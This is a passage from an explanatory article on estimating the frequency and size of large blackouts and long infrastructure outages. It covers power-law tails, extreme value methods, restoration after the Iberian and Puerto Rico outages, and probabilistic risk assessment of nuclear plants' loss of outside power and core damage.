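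Loading provides another test of whether cities alone determine α. If they do, a heavily loaded grid should have more blackouts of every size but the same slope. Dobson found that the slope for line outages changes with loading. Of the cascades that began in peak hours, 1.0% reached ten generations, compared with 0.4% at other times. This supports the idea that stress helps failures spread, but it doesn't refute the city-size explanation, because Dobson counted generations of line outages rather than customers.

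Janicka and colleagues say there is no consensus on the cause of the power laws. The two explanations could both be partly right, with loading determining how many lines fail and city sizes determining how many people those failures affect. Under either explanation, upgrading the network may make large blackouts less frequent without making the tail much thinner. Nesti and colleagues therefore suggest spending more on local generation and storage that can keep users supplied during a blackout of a given length.

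### Why restoration takes hours or months

If the equipment survives, the main task after a total blackout is to restart the grid. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. Operators therefore begin with plants that can start unaided, such as some hydroelectric stations, in a procedure called a black start. They use these plants to energise lines to larger ones, and reconnect customers in small blocks to keep demand from exceeding generation. Before joining two restored areas, they must match the frequency, voltage and timing of the alternating current in each. *Quantifying cascading power outages during climate extremes considering renewable energy integration* (2024) describes a complete blackout as far more demanding than an extensive outage on a working grid because of this restart process. Neighbouring grids can help by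 supplying power.

A restart usually takes hours or a few days, but repairing physical damage can take much longer because crews have to reach the site, clear it and install new equipment. Utilities keep spare poles and wire, but manufacturers build most large transformers to order, which can take a year or more. If no spare is available and the network has no other route for the power, the loss of even one transformer can cause a very long outage.

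The number of repair crews also limits how quickly service returns. If a storm causes 10,000 faults and crews can repair 500 a day, the last customers wait 20 days, even though each repair may take only a few hours. When a storm covers a whole region, neighbouring utilities have few crews to lend. Crews also tend to start with the repairs that reconnect the most people, so remote households often wait longest.

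Even in ordinary events, a few slow repairs determine when the work ends. *Models, metrics, and their formulas for typical electric power system resilience events* (2023) describes a typical North American transmission event among those with at least ten outages. It has 14 outages, and the first restoration comes after about half an hour. Restoration times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of about five hours. If the times are independent, about one in six exceeds a day, and the last line typically returns after nearly three days, though customers often regain power sooner. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* found that some common measures of event duration vary too much to be practical.

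### When services depend on one another

Power stations need fuel and often cooling water, while water pumps, gas compressors and mobile phone masts need electricity. Backup batteries and generators delay the effects of a power cut, but a long outage exhausts them. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, power cuts shut down some gas production equipment, which further reduced the fuel supply to power stations. Repairs also depend on communications. Hoff cites a study of earthquakes in Japan and Chile which found that losing communications made it harder to control the grid remotely and to coordinate repair teams.

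*Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* argues that many models exaggerate the danger of links between systems because they leave out the benefits of combining complementary capabilities. A communications network, for example, can help operators stop a cascade. Hoff reports that robustness fell with greater interdependence in simple models but rose in a more realistic one.

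Hoff, Sparks and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading failure propagation and perfect storms in interdependent infrastructures*, simulated how power failures could spread to the water supply in Phoenix, Arizona. They built artificial power and water networks from public data and ran 120,000 simulations, each beginning with the failure of transmission lines. In 89% of runs, those failures caused no outages at substations or in the water system, but in 3.69% they led to what the paper calls large cascading failures across both systems.

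In Hoff's dissertation, which contains an earlier version of the study, each simulation began with one to four randomly chosen lines failing at once. At least one water pump lost power in 4,427 runs, which make up the 3.69%. Many of these runs had minor effects. In 996 of them, no more than 36 of the 47,115 points in the water network lost any pressure. One of the most severe patterns, which occurred in 393 runs, reduced pressure at 36% of points and pushed 9% below the model's standard for adequate service. It is therefore wrong to describe the result, as people sometimes do, as a 4% chance that losing one critical substation will spread widely.

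The 3.69% is also conditional on the initial lines having failed, so an analyst must multiply it by the number of such initial failures per year to get a yearly frequency. A pump would lose power about once in 270 years if these failures happened once a decade, and about once every 2.7 years if they happened ten times a year. Even this calculation is too simple, because the simulations gave equal weight to failures of one, two, three and four lines, whereas 88% of initial events at the utility that Dobson and colleagues studied in 2017 involved only one line.

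The model also omits Phoenix's water tanks and backup generators, so it exaggerates how quickly a power cut would affect tap water. Hoff found that a flaw in the random number generator repeated some patterns of initial failure. The simulation is useful for finding weak points and showing how damage could spread, but it does not estimate how often Phoenix will lose its water.

### Iberia and Puerto Rico

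The Iberian blackout of April 2025 spread within seconds but did little lasting damage. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the final cascade began at 12:32:57, when 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The three initial losses came to about 2,000 MW, less than a tenth of the demand Spain eventually lost.

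The cascade spread through high voltage rather than overloaded lines. Many generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy. When they disconnected, the voltage rose and pushed other generators past their safety limits. Spain also had shunt reactors, equipment that absorbs reactive power, but operators had to switch them on by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32.

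The automatic defences disconnected customers, which is the right response to a shortage of generation but does not correct excessive voltage and can make it worse. ENTSO-E attributed the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, weak voltage control and rapid reductions in generators' output. The grid was largely intact, so operators mainly had to restart it, and they restored supply within 16 hours.

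Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut power to nearly all of the island's roughly 1.5 million customers. It wrecked transmission towers, poles and local lines across the island. Much of the generating capacity was on the south coast and much of the demand was in the north, so crews had to rebuild lines across the mountains between them. They also had to wait for materials and for workers from the mainland, and the utility was already bankrupt. About 100 days later, nearly half the customers still had no power, and the last ones waited about 11 months to get it back.

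If nearly half of Puerto Rico's about 3 million people were without power for at least 100 days, they lost more than 3 billion person-hours of supply. That is over ten times the rough total for the Iberian blackout, which affected far more people than live in Puerto Rico.

On 18 April 2018, while repairs were still under way, an excavator damaged a transmission line and blacked out all of Puerto Rico again. This time most of the grid was intact, and nearly everyone who had lost power got it back within about a day.

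## How is a 100-year outage estimated from a few decades of records?

The simplest way to estimate how often outages of a given size occur is to count them in the record and divide by the record's length. This works for outages that occur every year or two. But most consistent records cover only a few decades, so they contain few or no 100-year outages, and such small counts are compatible with a very wide range of frequencies. Analysts narrow the range by adding evidence from other grids, or by using the more numerous smaller outages to estimate the frequency of larger ones.

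### One event, or none

Suppose a region has had one severe outage in 20 years. The natural estimate is one every 20 years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 3.6 years to one every 790 years. The record would be surprising at either end of this interval. If such outages occurred once every 3.6 years on average, a 20-year record would contain an average of 5.6, and the chance of seeing one or none would be 2.5%. If they occurred once every 790 years on average, the chance of seeing at least one in 20 years would also be 2.5%.

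A record with no outages still sets an upper limit on their frequency. If outages occur at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out frequencies above about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, because a complication that has not occurred in n operations could still have a risk as high as 3/n.

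If a region has had no severe outage in 80 years, the rule of three excludes only the possibility that such outages happen more often than about once every 27 years. A 100-year outage would have a 45% chance of not appearing in an 80-year record. Showing with 95% confidence that the annual chance is below 1% would take about 300 years without a severe outage.

Adding upper limits of this kind for separate causes gives too high a limit for the total. Suppose ten different causes could each black out the region, and none has done so in 80 years. The rule of three gives a limit of 3.7% a year for each cause, and these add up to 37%. But applying the rule to all ten causes together gives a limit of only 3.7%, because the region has had no blackout from any of them. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule because its pessimistic estimates compound when analysts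 combine probabilities.

### How a prior changes the answer

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible frequencies before the analyst looks at the record. The record then updates it. For events that arrive at random, the most convenient prior is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a and b. After k events in T years, the mean estimate of the annual frequency is:

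(a + k) / (b + T)

The table compares three priors. Statisticians use the first two to express ignorance. The flat prior treats all frequencies as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to low ones. The third prior represents evidence from similar grids and counts as much as one outage observed in 100 years. Each cell gives the mean frequency, followed by the 95% interval or upper limit.

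| Prior | One event in 20 years | No events in 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 in 10 years (1 in 3.6 to 1 in 83) | 1 in 80 years (at most 1 in 27) |
| Jeffreys (a = 0.5, b = 0) | 1 in 13 years (1 in 4.3 to 1 in 185) | 1 in 160 years (at most 1 in 42) |
| Similar grids (a = 1, b = 100) | 1 in 60 years (1 in 22 to 1 in 495) | 1 in 180 years (at most 1 in 60) |

When the record contains no events, the two "ignorant" priors give estimates that differ by a factor of two. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for informative priors partly because of such conflicts. It also warns that a deliberately cautious upper limit can backfire when used in a later calculation, and recommends using the whole distribution of possible frequencies instead.

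For a grid with one event in 20 years of records, an informative prior based on grids judged similar lowers the mean estimate from one event in 10 years to one in 60. This improves the estimate if the other grids face the same storms and have similar equipment. Otherwise, the narrower interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is.

### Annual maxima

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that uses observed large events to estimate the likelihood of even larger ones. Its oldest method keeps only the largest event of each year. If event sizes have a fat tail, these annual maxima approximately follow a Fréchet distribution:

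P(largest event of the year ≤ x) = exp(−(θ/x)^α)

Here θ sets the scale, and α is the tail index of the events themselves.

Arul, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *The power law character of off-site power failures*, applied this method to less than 20 years of data from three Indian nuclear sites, which need emergency power whenever they lose their outside supply. For each site, they ranked each year's longest loss of supply from shortest to longest and gave the i-th of N values a cumulative probability F of (i − 0.3)/(N + 0.4). A Fréchet distribution forms a straight line with slope α when −ln(−ln F) is plotted against the logarithm of duration, and the analyst can extend this line beyond the data.

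Arul and colleagues concluded that a 20-hour loss of power was likely within 15 years at Tarapur, 50 years at a test reactor in Kalpakkam and 100 years at the power station there. The two Kalpakkam results differ even though the plants are in the same place. The paper attributed the higher likelihood at Tarapur and the test reactor to more recorded failures of on-site equipment, so the figures reflect each plant's own equipment as well as the grid. It described the results as indicative only.

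Their figures are for the most probable length of the longest outage in n years, which is shorter than the n-year outage. If α is 1, the most probable longest outage in 50 years has a return period of only 25 years, and there is an 86% chance that the actual longest outage will exceed it. Backup fuel sized for the most probable longest outage would therefore usually be too little for the actual one.

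### Peaks over a threshold

Using only annual maxima, the largest outage in each year, discards data. A 20-year record yields only 20 values, and the second-largest outage of a bad year is excluded even if it was larger than any in the other 19 years. Many analysts therefore keep every event above a high threshold, u. They first merge related events, because the method treats events as independent.

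Under mild conditions, the amount by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale is σ and the shape is ξ (xi). If ξ is positive, the tail is fat and α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. If ξ is negative, sizes have an upper limit at u − σ/ξ. The analyst can therefore estimate the type of tail from the data instead of assuming it.

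The analyst then counts the average number of events above the threshold each year, λ. The size with a return period of T years is approximately:

x_T = u + (σ/ξ) × ((λT)^ξ − 1)

For an exact Pareto tail, σ equals ξu and the formula simplifies to x_T = u × (λT)^(1/α).

### The Hill estimator

If the tail is clearly fat, the analyst can estimate α alone. The formula that Clauset and colleagues use, α = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min), is the Hill estimator. It works because ln(x / x_min) is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α when x follows a Pareto distribution, so the average of ln(x_i / x_min) in the data estimates 1/α.

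Suppose five blackouts exceed a threshold of 1,000 MW, with sizes of 1,200, 1,500, 2,000, 4,000 and 10,000 MW. If each size is divided by the threshold, the natural logarithms of the results average 0.99, and α is the reciprocal of that average, about 1.0. If the largest blackout had been 40,000 MW, the average size would rise from 3,740 to 9,740 MW, but α would fall only to 0.79. The standard error of α is roughly α/√n, or about 0.45 for five blackouts. With the 102 events in the Western tail, it falls to 0.10.

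### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold leaves few events to fit, while a low one includes ordinary events that may not follow the same curve as the extremes. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. They also noted that analysts often ignore the uncertainty this choice creates.

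They compared most of these procedures on summer rainfall in Padua, Italy, from 1878 to 2016. Methods that fitted the generalized Pareto distribution gave a 100-year daily rainfall of 108 to 125 mm. Methods based mostly on the Hill estimator gave 48 to 348 mm. The lowest estimate is wrong, because about 45 summer days in the record exceeded 48 mm, or about one every three years. The method of Clauset and colleagues, which researchers often use for blackouts, gave 146 mm, higher than any of the generalized Pareto estimates.

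The Hill estimator assumes a Pareto tail, so it suits blackouts better than rain. The Padua tail is much thinner than a typical blackout tail. But very fat tails cause problems for the alternatives too. Belzile and Davison found that the usual way of fitting a generalized Pareto distribution performs worse when ξ is 0.5 or more. They added that such tails are rare in practice, but blackout sizes with an α near 1 have a ξ near 1. A popular visual check plots the average excess against the threshold. It requires a finite mean, so it fails when α is 1 or less.

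Outage analysts also have to compromise. When Ahmad and Dobson studied the number of line outages per event, the power law fitted best from 16 or 20 outages upwards, but they set the threshold at 10 because they needed more events to keep the error small.

### A 100-year blackout in western North America

The Western data of Carreras and colleagues imply 243 blackouts above 1,000 MW in 200 years, or 1.215 a year. Over 100 years, λT is 121.5, so the 100-year blackout is:

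1,000 MW × 121.5^(1/α)

Their estimate of α is 0.98, with a standard error of 0.10. Two standard errors either side give a range of 0.78 to 1.18. In the last column, the Pareto tail is assumed to end at 150,000 MW, about the size of the whole system.

| α | 10-year blackout, no limit | 100-year blackout, no limit | 100-year blackout, tail ends at 150,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 25,000 MW | 470,000 MW | 97,000 MW |
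| 0.98 | 13,000 MW | 134,000 MW | 70,000 MW |
| 1.18 | 8,300 MW | 58,000 MW | 46,000 MW |

Errors in α have a larger effect the further the estimate extrapolates. With no upper limit on blackout size, the highest 10-year estimate is three times the lowest, and the highest 100-year estimate is eight times the lowest. Uncertainty about λ matters less. The 22-year record contains about 27 blackouts above 1,000 MW, which gives a 95% interval for λ of 0.81 to 1.79 a year. With α at 0.98, the 100-year size then ranges from about 88,000 to 199,000 MW.

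A 470,000 MW blackout is impossible because it would be three times the size of the system. The curve therefore cannot stay straight up to the 100-year size, although α could still be 0.78 for the blackouts on record. Even the central estimate of 134,000 MW would be close to a total collapse and is more than four times the largest blackout in the data.

Ending the tail at 150,000 MW makes the estimates look much more precise, mostly because it assumes that blackouts become very rare as they approach that limit. If every cascade that would have grown past 150,000 MW instead blacked out the entire grid, total collapse would occur about once in 112 years if α is 0.98, once in 41 years if it is 0.78 and once in 304 years if it is 1.18. A lognormal curve through the counts at 1,000 and 10,000 MW gives a 100-year blackout of only about 36,000 MW. The record is therefore compatible with a 100-year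 blackout of between a quarter of the grid and all of it.

### Why averages mislead

Unlike a 100-year estimate, an average blackout size requires no extrapolation, but it is a reliable summary only if the records are long enough for it to settle. Carreras and colleagues tested how long that takes. They drew 200,000 artificial blackouts from a curve through the data on 111 Western blackouts of at least 100 MW, a technique called bootstrapping. At about five blackouts a year, this represents 40,000 years of operation. The artificial blackouts had a mean of about 1,500 MW and a standard deviation of about 4,500 MW.

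They then calculated the average for many simulated periods of one year and ten years.

| Average blackout size in the period | Share of one-year periods | Share of ten-year periods |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 MW | 66% | 28% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 MW | 15% | 53% |
| 2,000 to 3,000 MW | 9% | 16% |
| Above 3,000 MW | 10% | 3% |

A ten-year average is within 500 MW of the true mean only slightly more than half the time. After 50 years, the standard error is still about 280 MW, nearly a fifth of the mean. The yearly average is below 1,000 MW in about two years out of three, so anyone who judges the grid by a typical year will underestimate the risk.

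The real problem is probably worse than in the test, because the artificial blackouts almost never exceeded the largest recorded one and the test assumed that the grid did not change. Carreras and colleagues recommend publishing the exceedance curve instead of the mean. They also suggest tracking how many outages start and how far each one spreads on average. The average spread does not have a fat tail, and a large utility can estimate it from one year of data.

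Average outage costs can also depend heavily on a few extreme events. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, estimated what each outage event cost customers at five American utilities. At one utility, the costliest 10% of events ranged from about $1 to more than $5,000 per customer served. At three of the five, the 95% interval for the tail index α lay entirely below 1, and for such values the mean is infinite unless cost has an upper limit. They concluded that a common risk measure, the average cost of the worst few per cent of events, is impractical for such data. The minimum cost in that worst group is still usable because it does not depend on how extreme the largest events are.

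### An index that uses logarithms

Ahmad and Dobson designed an index that settles within a few years. Their System Average Large Event Duration Index (SALEDI) adds up logarithms of customer-minutes instead of the customer-minutes themselves:

SALEDI = (1 / years of data) × Σ ln(M_i / M_large)

M_i is the customer-minutes interrupted in event i, divided by the number of customers the utility serves. The sum includes only events above M_large, the threshold for a large event. SALEDI equals the number of large events per year multiplied by their average logarithm, which is 1/α by the Hill estimator. It therefore rises when large events become more frequent or the tail becomes fatter.

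If the tail is Pareto, the logarithms are exponentially distributed, and their average is easy to estimate. With n large events, the standard error of SALEDI is √(2/n) of its value, so 200 events give a standard error of 10%. The five utilities collect that many in 1.5 to 5 years. Without logarithms, the index would need between 18,000 and 370,000 events for the same accuracy if the tail follows a power law up to a month-long blackout of every customer. The advantage is smaller in the Boston area if its tail is lognormal, because 800 events would then be enough without logarithms.

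SALEDI is this stable because it gives disasters little weight. At the unnamed northeastern utility, the largest event was about 7,200 times the threshold. It adds 8.9 to the sum of logarithms, about the same as nine events each 2.7 times the threshold, yet it left customers without power for nearly 300 times as many minutes as those nine events combined. SALEDI is good for checking whether a utility's large events are becoming more frequent or more severe, but it does not measure the total harm they cause.

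### Can the curve be extended?

The grid may have changed since the outages were recorded, partly because large blackouts prompt upgrades. Carreras and colleagues used the Hurst exponent to look for lasting effects of past blackouts. The exponent is 0.5 when blackouts have no long-term correlation and higher when large ones tend to follow large ones. For power lost, it was 0.60 in the East, which suggests a mild effect, and 0.46 in the West, which gives no clear evidence of one.

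Changes in frequency are easier to see. Carreras and colleagues fitted a model to the gaps between Western blackouts that allows the rate to drift between 0.015 and 0.034 a day, more than a twofold range. If the rate of large blackouts doubles and α stays at 0.98, the unlimited 100-year size also doubles. Analysts can let the threshold vary with time, season or other conditions, but Belzile and Davison point out that such models need a lot of data. A 100-year estimate therefore applies to a grid like the one in the record and is not a forecast for the next century.

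The largest failures may also follow a different probability distribution from the rest. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* examines whether extreme events, including regional blackouts, are a smooth continuation of smaller ones or "outliers". For the Boston area, extending the power law of Ahmad and Dobson gives a 100-year event of about 97 minutes per customer served. On the same extrapolation, an area-wide blackout averaging five hours per customer would occur only once in about 500 years. But the largest event in the 11-year utility log averaged 16 minutes per customer, so the log provides almost no evidence about a collapse of the high-voltage grid that supplies the whole area.

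For the northeastern utility, the same calculation gives about 10,700 minutes, equivalent to every customer losing power for more than a week. That is 13 times the largest event in its six-year log. The two results differ mainly because the Boston area has a thinner tail.

A model can fit the data well and still extrapolate badly. Belzile and Davison give the example of the normal distribution, or bell curve. In theory, its excesses over a threshold approach an exponential distribution, with ξ equal to zero, as the threshold rises. But they do so extremely slowly, and fits to realistic samples give a negative ξ, which wrongly implies that the values have an upper limit. More data from the middle of the distribution would not correct this error.

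Even so, Ahmad and Dobson consider extrapolation more reasonable than ignoring events larger than those on record. A simple calculation supports them. If the grid does not change and the years are independent, the largest blackout in a 122-year period is equally likely to occur in any of those years. After a 22-year record, the chance of a blackout larger than any recorded in the next 100 years is therefore 100/122, or 82%. This result does not depend on α or on the shape of the tail. A planner who treats the largest recorded blackout as the worst case is also extrapolating, by assuming that larger blackouts cannot happen.

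## How do engineers calculate the chance of a long failure from its parts?

Very long outages are rare, but generators, pumps, switches and other parts of an infrastructure system fail often enough for engineers to measure their reliability. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines these measurements to estimate how often a long outage would occur, even if none ever has. It requires a list of the ways the system can fail, rather than a guess about the tail of an outage distribution.

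Most of the evidence on how well probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) works comes from nuclear power. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and plants normally use electricity to remove it. US operators therefore report each loss of grid power in detail, including how long it lasted.

### Event trees and fault trees

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with a list of initiating events, which are disturbances that could lead to an accident, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a loss of grid power. For each one, the analyst draws an event tree that branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Each path through the tree is a possible accident sequence. To calculate its frequency, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the initiating event by the probability of each branch along the path, given the events before it.

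Analysts usually find the probability that a safeguard fails by drawing a fault tree, which traces the failure back to combinations of component failures. If several components must all fail, and they fail independently, analysts multiply their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, analysts add the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

Suppose a hospital loses grid power once every five years. It has two backup generators, either of which can supply the building, and one switch that connects them. Each generator fails 1% of the time when needed, and the switch fails 0.02% of the time. If the generators are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time (1% × 1%). Backup power then fails in 0.03% of grid outages, and the hospital loses all power about once in 17,000 years.

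### Failures with a shared cause

Backup generators are rarely independent. They may use the same contaminated fuel, stand in the same flooded basement or have the same design fault. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure, and the simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model. This assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures have a cause that disables all the similar components at once. If each of two generators fails with probability p, the chance that both fail is:

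βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each generator fails 1% of the time (p) and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), shared causes disable both generators 0.1% of the time and independent failures do so 0.008% of the time. Both generators fail about 0.11% of the time in total, roughly eleven times as often as if all failures were independent. The hospital loses all power about once in 3,900 years instead of once in 17,000.

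A third generator would only reduce the chance of losing every generator from 0.108% to 0.100%. If failures were independent, it would reduce that chance a hundredfold. The beta-factor model is pessimistic here because it assumes that any shared cause disables all three generators, while more detailed models allow it to disable just two.

Extra generators also improve real emergency power systems less than they would if generators failed independently. Ma (2025), in *System Study*, used plant models from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to calculate how often these systems would fail during the 24 hours after a loss of grid power. Across 93 reactors, the average was 0.30% where a plant needs one of two generators, 0.13% where it needs one of three and 0.045% where it needs one of four or more. If only independent generator failures mattered, a 0.30% failure rate would mean that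 each generator fails about 5% of the time, so a third would prevent about 95% of system failures, but the calculated reduction is 57%. Shared causes of generator failure explain only part of this difference, because generators also depend on common cooling and wiring, and the plants differ in design. The power stations that supply a grid can also fail together, for example in extreme cold.

### How often nuclear plants lose outside power

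Idaho National Laboratory analyses losses of outside power for the NRC. Johnson and Ma (2024), in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events*, counted 32 cases between 2009 and 2023 in which an operating reactor lost all outside power and shut down. Reactors operated for a combined 1,362 years in that period, so the average was about one loss per 43 years of a reactor's operation.

| Cause | Losses | Rate per reactor-year | Still out after 4 hours | After 8 hours | After 24 hours | Return period for more than 24 hours |
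|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant equipment | 6 | 0.0048 | 34.7% | 23.9% | 11.3% | 1,900 years |
| Switchyard | 9 | 0.0070 | 26.5% | 15.0% | 4.6% | 3,100 years |
| Grid | 7 | 0.0055 | 22.3% | 10.1% | 1.9% | 9,600 years |
| Weather | 10 | 0.0074 | 58.7% | 44.9% | 24.8% | 540 years |
| All causes | 32 | 0.0247 | 36.8% | 24.6% | 11.4% | 360 years |

The switchyard is the high-voltage equipment that connects a plant to the grid. "Weather" covers only widespread severe weather, so a lightning strike on one transformer counts as a plant or switchyard failure. The rates are slightly higher than simple counts would give, mostly because Johnson and Ma used the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an event to each count.

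The last column is each rate multiplied by the probability that power is still out after 24 hours. For weather, this is 0.00742 × 0.248 = 0.00184 a year, or once in about 540 years. The four causes add up to 0.0028 a year, or once in about 360 years. The same calculation gives a loss of more than 4 hours once in 110 years and one of more than 8 hours once in 165 years.

Weather causes 30% of the losses but two-thirds of those that last more than a day. Its share of all losses, including those at reactors that were already shut down, rose from 16% in 1987–2008 to 33% in 2009–2023. The share rose because other losses became much rarer, while weather losses continued at about one a year.

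These return periods are for a single reactor. US reactors together operate for about 86 reactor-years each year, so a loss of more than 24 hours should affect one of them about every four years on average.

The estimates are less certain for longer durations. Johnson and Ma fitted a lognormal distribution to the recovery times for each cause. Extending these curves to a week gives an estimate of about one loss lasting more than a week in 2,100 reactor-years, but most of that figure comes from a curve fitted to just 20 weather events. Even the share of weather losses lasting more than 24 hours could be anywhere from 13% to 41%, based on uncertainty about the median recovery time alone.

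### When the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying a rate by a duration probability works only if both describe the same kind of event. Johnson and Ma took the rates from 2009–2023 but the durations from 1997–2023, because the recent durations did not fit a lognormal distribution. Their trend line for recovery time rises from about one hour in 1997 to more than six in 2023, so the pooled durations may understate how long losses last today.

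However, the pooled data also include reactors that were already shut down when they lost power. Recovery typically took longer at these reactors, and the slowdown was statistically significant only for them. The table could therefore overstate how long power stays out at an operating plant. Its durations run until the estimated time when operators could have restored power to safety equipment, which is sometimes earlier than when they did.

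Losses at different reactors are not independent either. If they were, a reactor whose neighbour lost power would have about a 1 in 15,000 chance of losing power on the same day, at the average rate. Between 2009 and 2023, at least one reactor at a multi-reactor site lost power in 22 cases, and in 6 of them all the site's reactors did. The August 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States cut power to nine reactors at seven sites.

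Shared causes matter even more in the next step, which combines the loss of outside power with the failure of emergency power. For a plant that needs one of two generators, engineers multiply the frequency of outside power losses longer than 24 hours (0.0028 per reactor-year) by the chance that both generators fail (0.30%). The combined failure is then expected about once in 120,000 reactor-years. This assumes that whatever cuts the outside power does not damage the generators. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the generators.

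### WASH-1400 and the Lewis review

The NRC's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400, was the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. In the NRC staff guide *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) credit the study with changing engineers' priorities. Designers had concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, but WASH-1400 found that small breaks could contribute more to the total risk. It also drew attention to human error and common-cause failures.

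In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the use of event trees and fault trees, but could not tell whether the accident probabilities in WASH-1400 were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. WASH-1400 had identified both small leaks and human error as important, so the accident supported its list of dangers, but a single accident was not enough to test its probabilities.

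### Predicted and observed core damage

Reactors have now run long enough to test such calculations roughly. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) counted five commercial reactors with core damage in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The observed rate is 1 in 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

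They compared this with a predicted rate of 1 in 100,000, the maximum that international guidelines allow for new plants. The limit for older plants is 1 in 10,000. The table shows how likely the observed accidents would be at each of these rates and at the WASH-1400 estimate.

| True rate per reactor-year | Expected in 15,000 reactor-years | Chance of at least three | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
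| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 19% | 1.9% |
| 1 in 20,000 (WASH-1400) | 0.75 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.15 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |

Counting the Fukushima reactor failures as one accident, for a total of three, is the fairer test because they shared a cause and the calculation assumes independent events. Even with only three accidents, the record practically rules out 1 in 100,000 as the historical average for the world's reactors, but it is compatible with 1 in 10,000. The WASH-1400 estimate looks too low, but not absurdly so.

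The estimates for Fukushima itself were far lower. Its owner, TEPCO, had put the chance of core damage during full-power operation at about one in a million per reactor-year, according to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014). That figure covered only part of the risk, because TEPCO analysed only failures that started inside the plant and left out earthquakes and tsunamis. TEPCO also treated each reactor separately and assumed that one without power could get it from its neighbour, which reactors 1, 2 and 3 could not do in 2011.

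Near misses provide more data than accidents. An analyst uses a PRA model to estimate how likely each near miss was to end in core damage, then adds up these probabilities and divides the total by the number of reactor-years. Ten near misses with a 1% chance each would count as a tenth of an accident. With this method, Wheatley and colleagues (2018) found that the US rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island. Their recent estimate is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and perhaps as low as 1 in 100,000, similar to current PRA results. This agreement is encouraging, but it is not an independent check because the near-miss probabilities also come from PRA models.

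### Accident statistics instead of models

Some researchers prefer to estimate nuclear risk directly from past accidents. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014 that killed at least one person or caused at least $50,000 of damage. They included accidents at mines and fuel factories as well as at reactors, and measured severity by total cost, with $6 million added for each death.

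Accidents costing more than $20 million had fallen to about one a year worldwide. But the tail index α for accidents since 1980 was only about 0.55, lower than most estimates for blackouts. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60% of the damage in the whole data set.

They also found signs that the worst accidents follow a different distribution from the rest. The four largest radiation releases were all much larger than a power law fitted to smaller releases would predict. They called such events "dragon kings" and suggested that beyond some point an accident becomes uncontrollable. The statistical support is modest (p = 0.04, from 15 releases).

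From these results, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette calculated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. The period was 27 years for Chernobyl and 10 for Three Mile Island. For accidents above $1.1 billion, these forecasts use an even fatter tail, with an α of 0.4 estimated from only five events. They acknowledged "tremendous estimation uncertainty", and their journal article, *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015), gave a range of 60 to 150 years for a 50% chance of another Fukushima.

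The nuclear industry and its regulators usually reply that plants differ and have improved. Siu and colleagues made this argument against similar studies that followed Fukushima. They wrote that past accidents are a guide to a plant's future only if all the plants in the data have the same design and operating conditions. But the main risks depend on details of each plant, and operators have made major safety improvements after accidents and probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). The assumption of similarity is more reasonable for individual components, so PRAs use pooled data on pumps and generators.

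This is a good reason not to apply a worldwide average to a particular plant. However, differences between plants cannot explain why the world has had more accidents than a rate of 1 in 100,000 implies. The expected worldwide total is the sum of the plants' risks, whether or not they are equal. If the total is too high, some plants must have had a risk above that rate.

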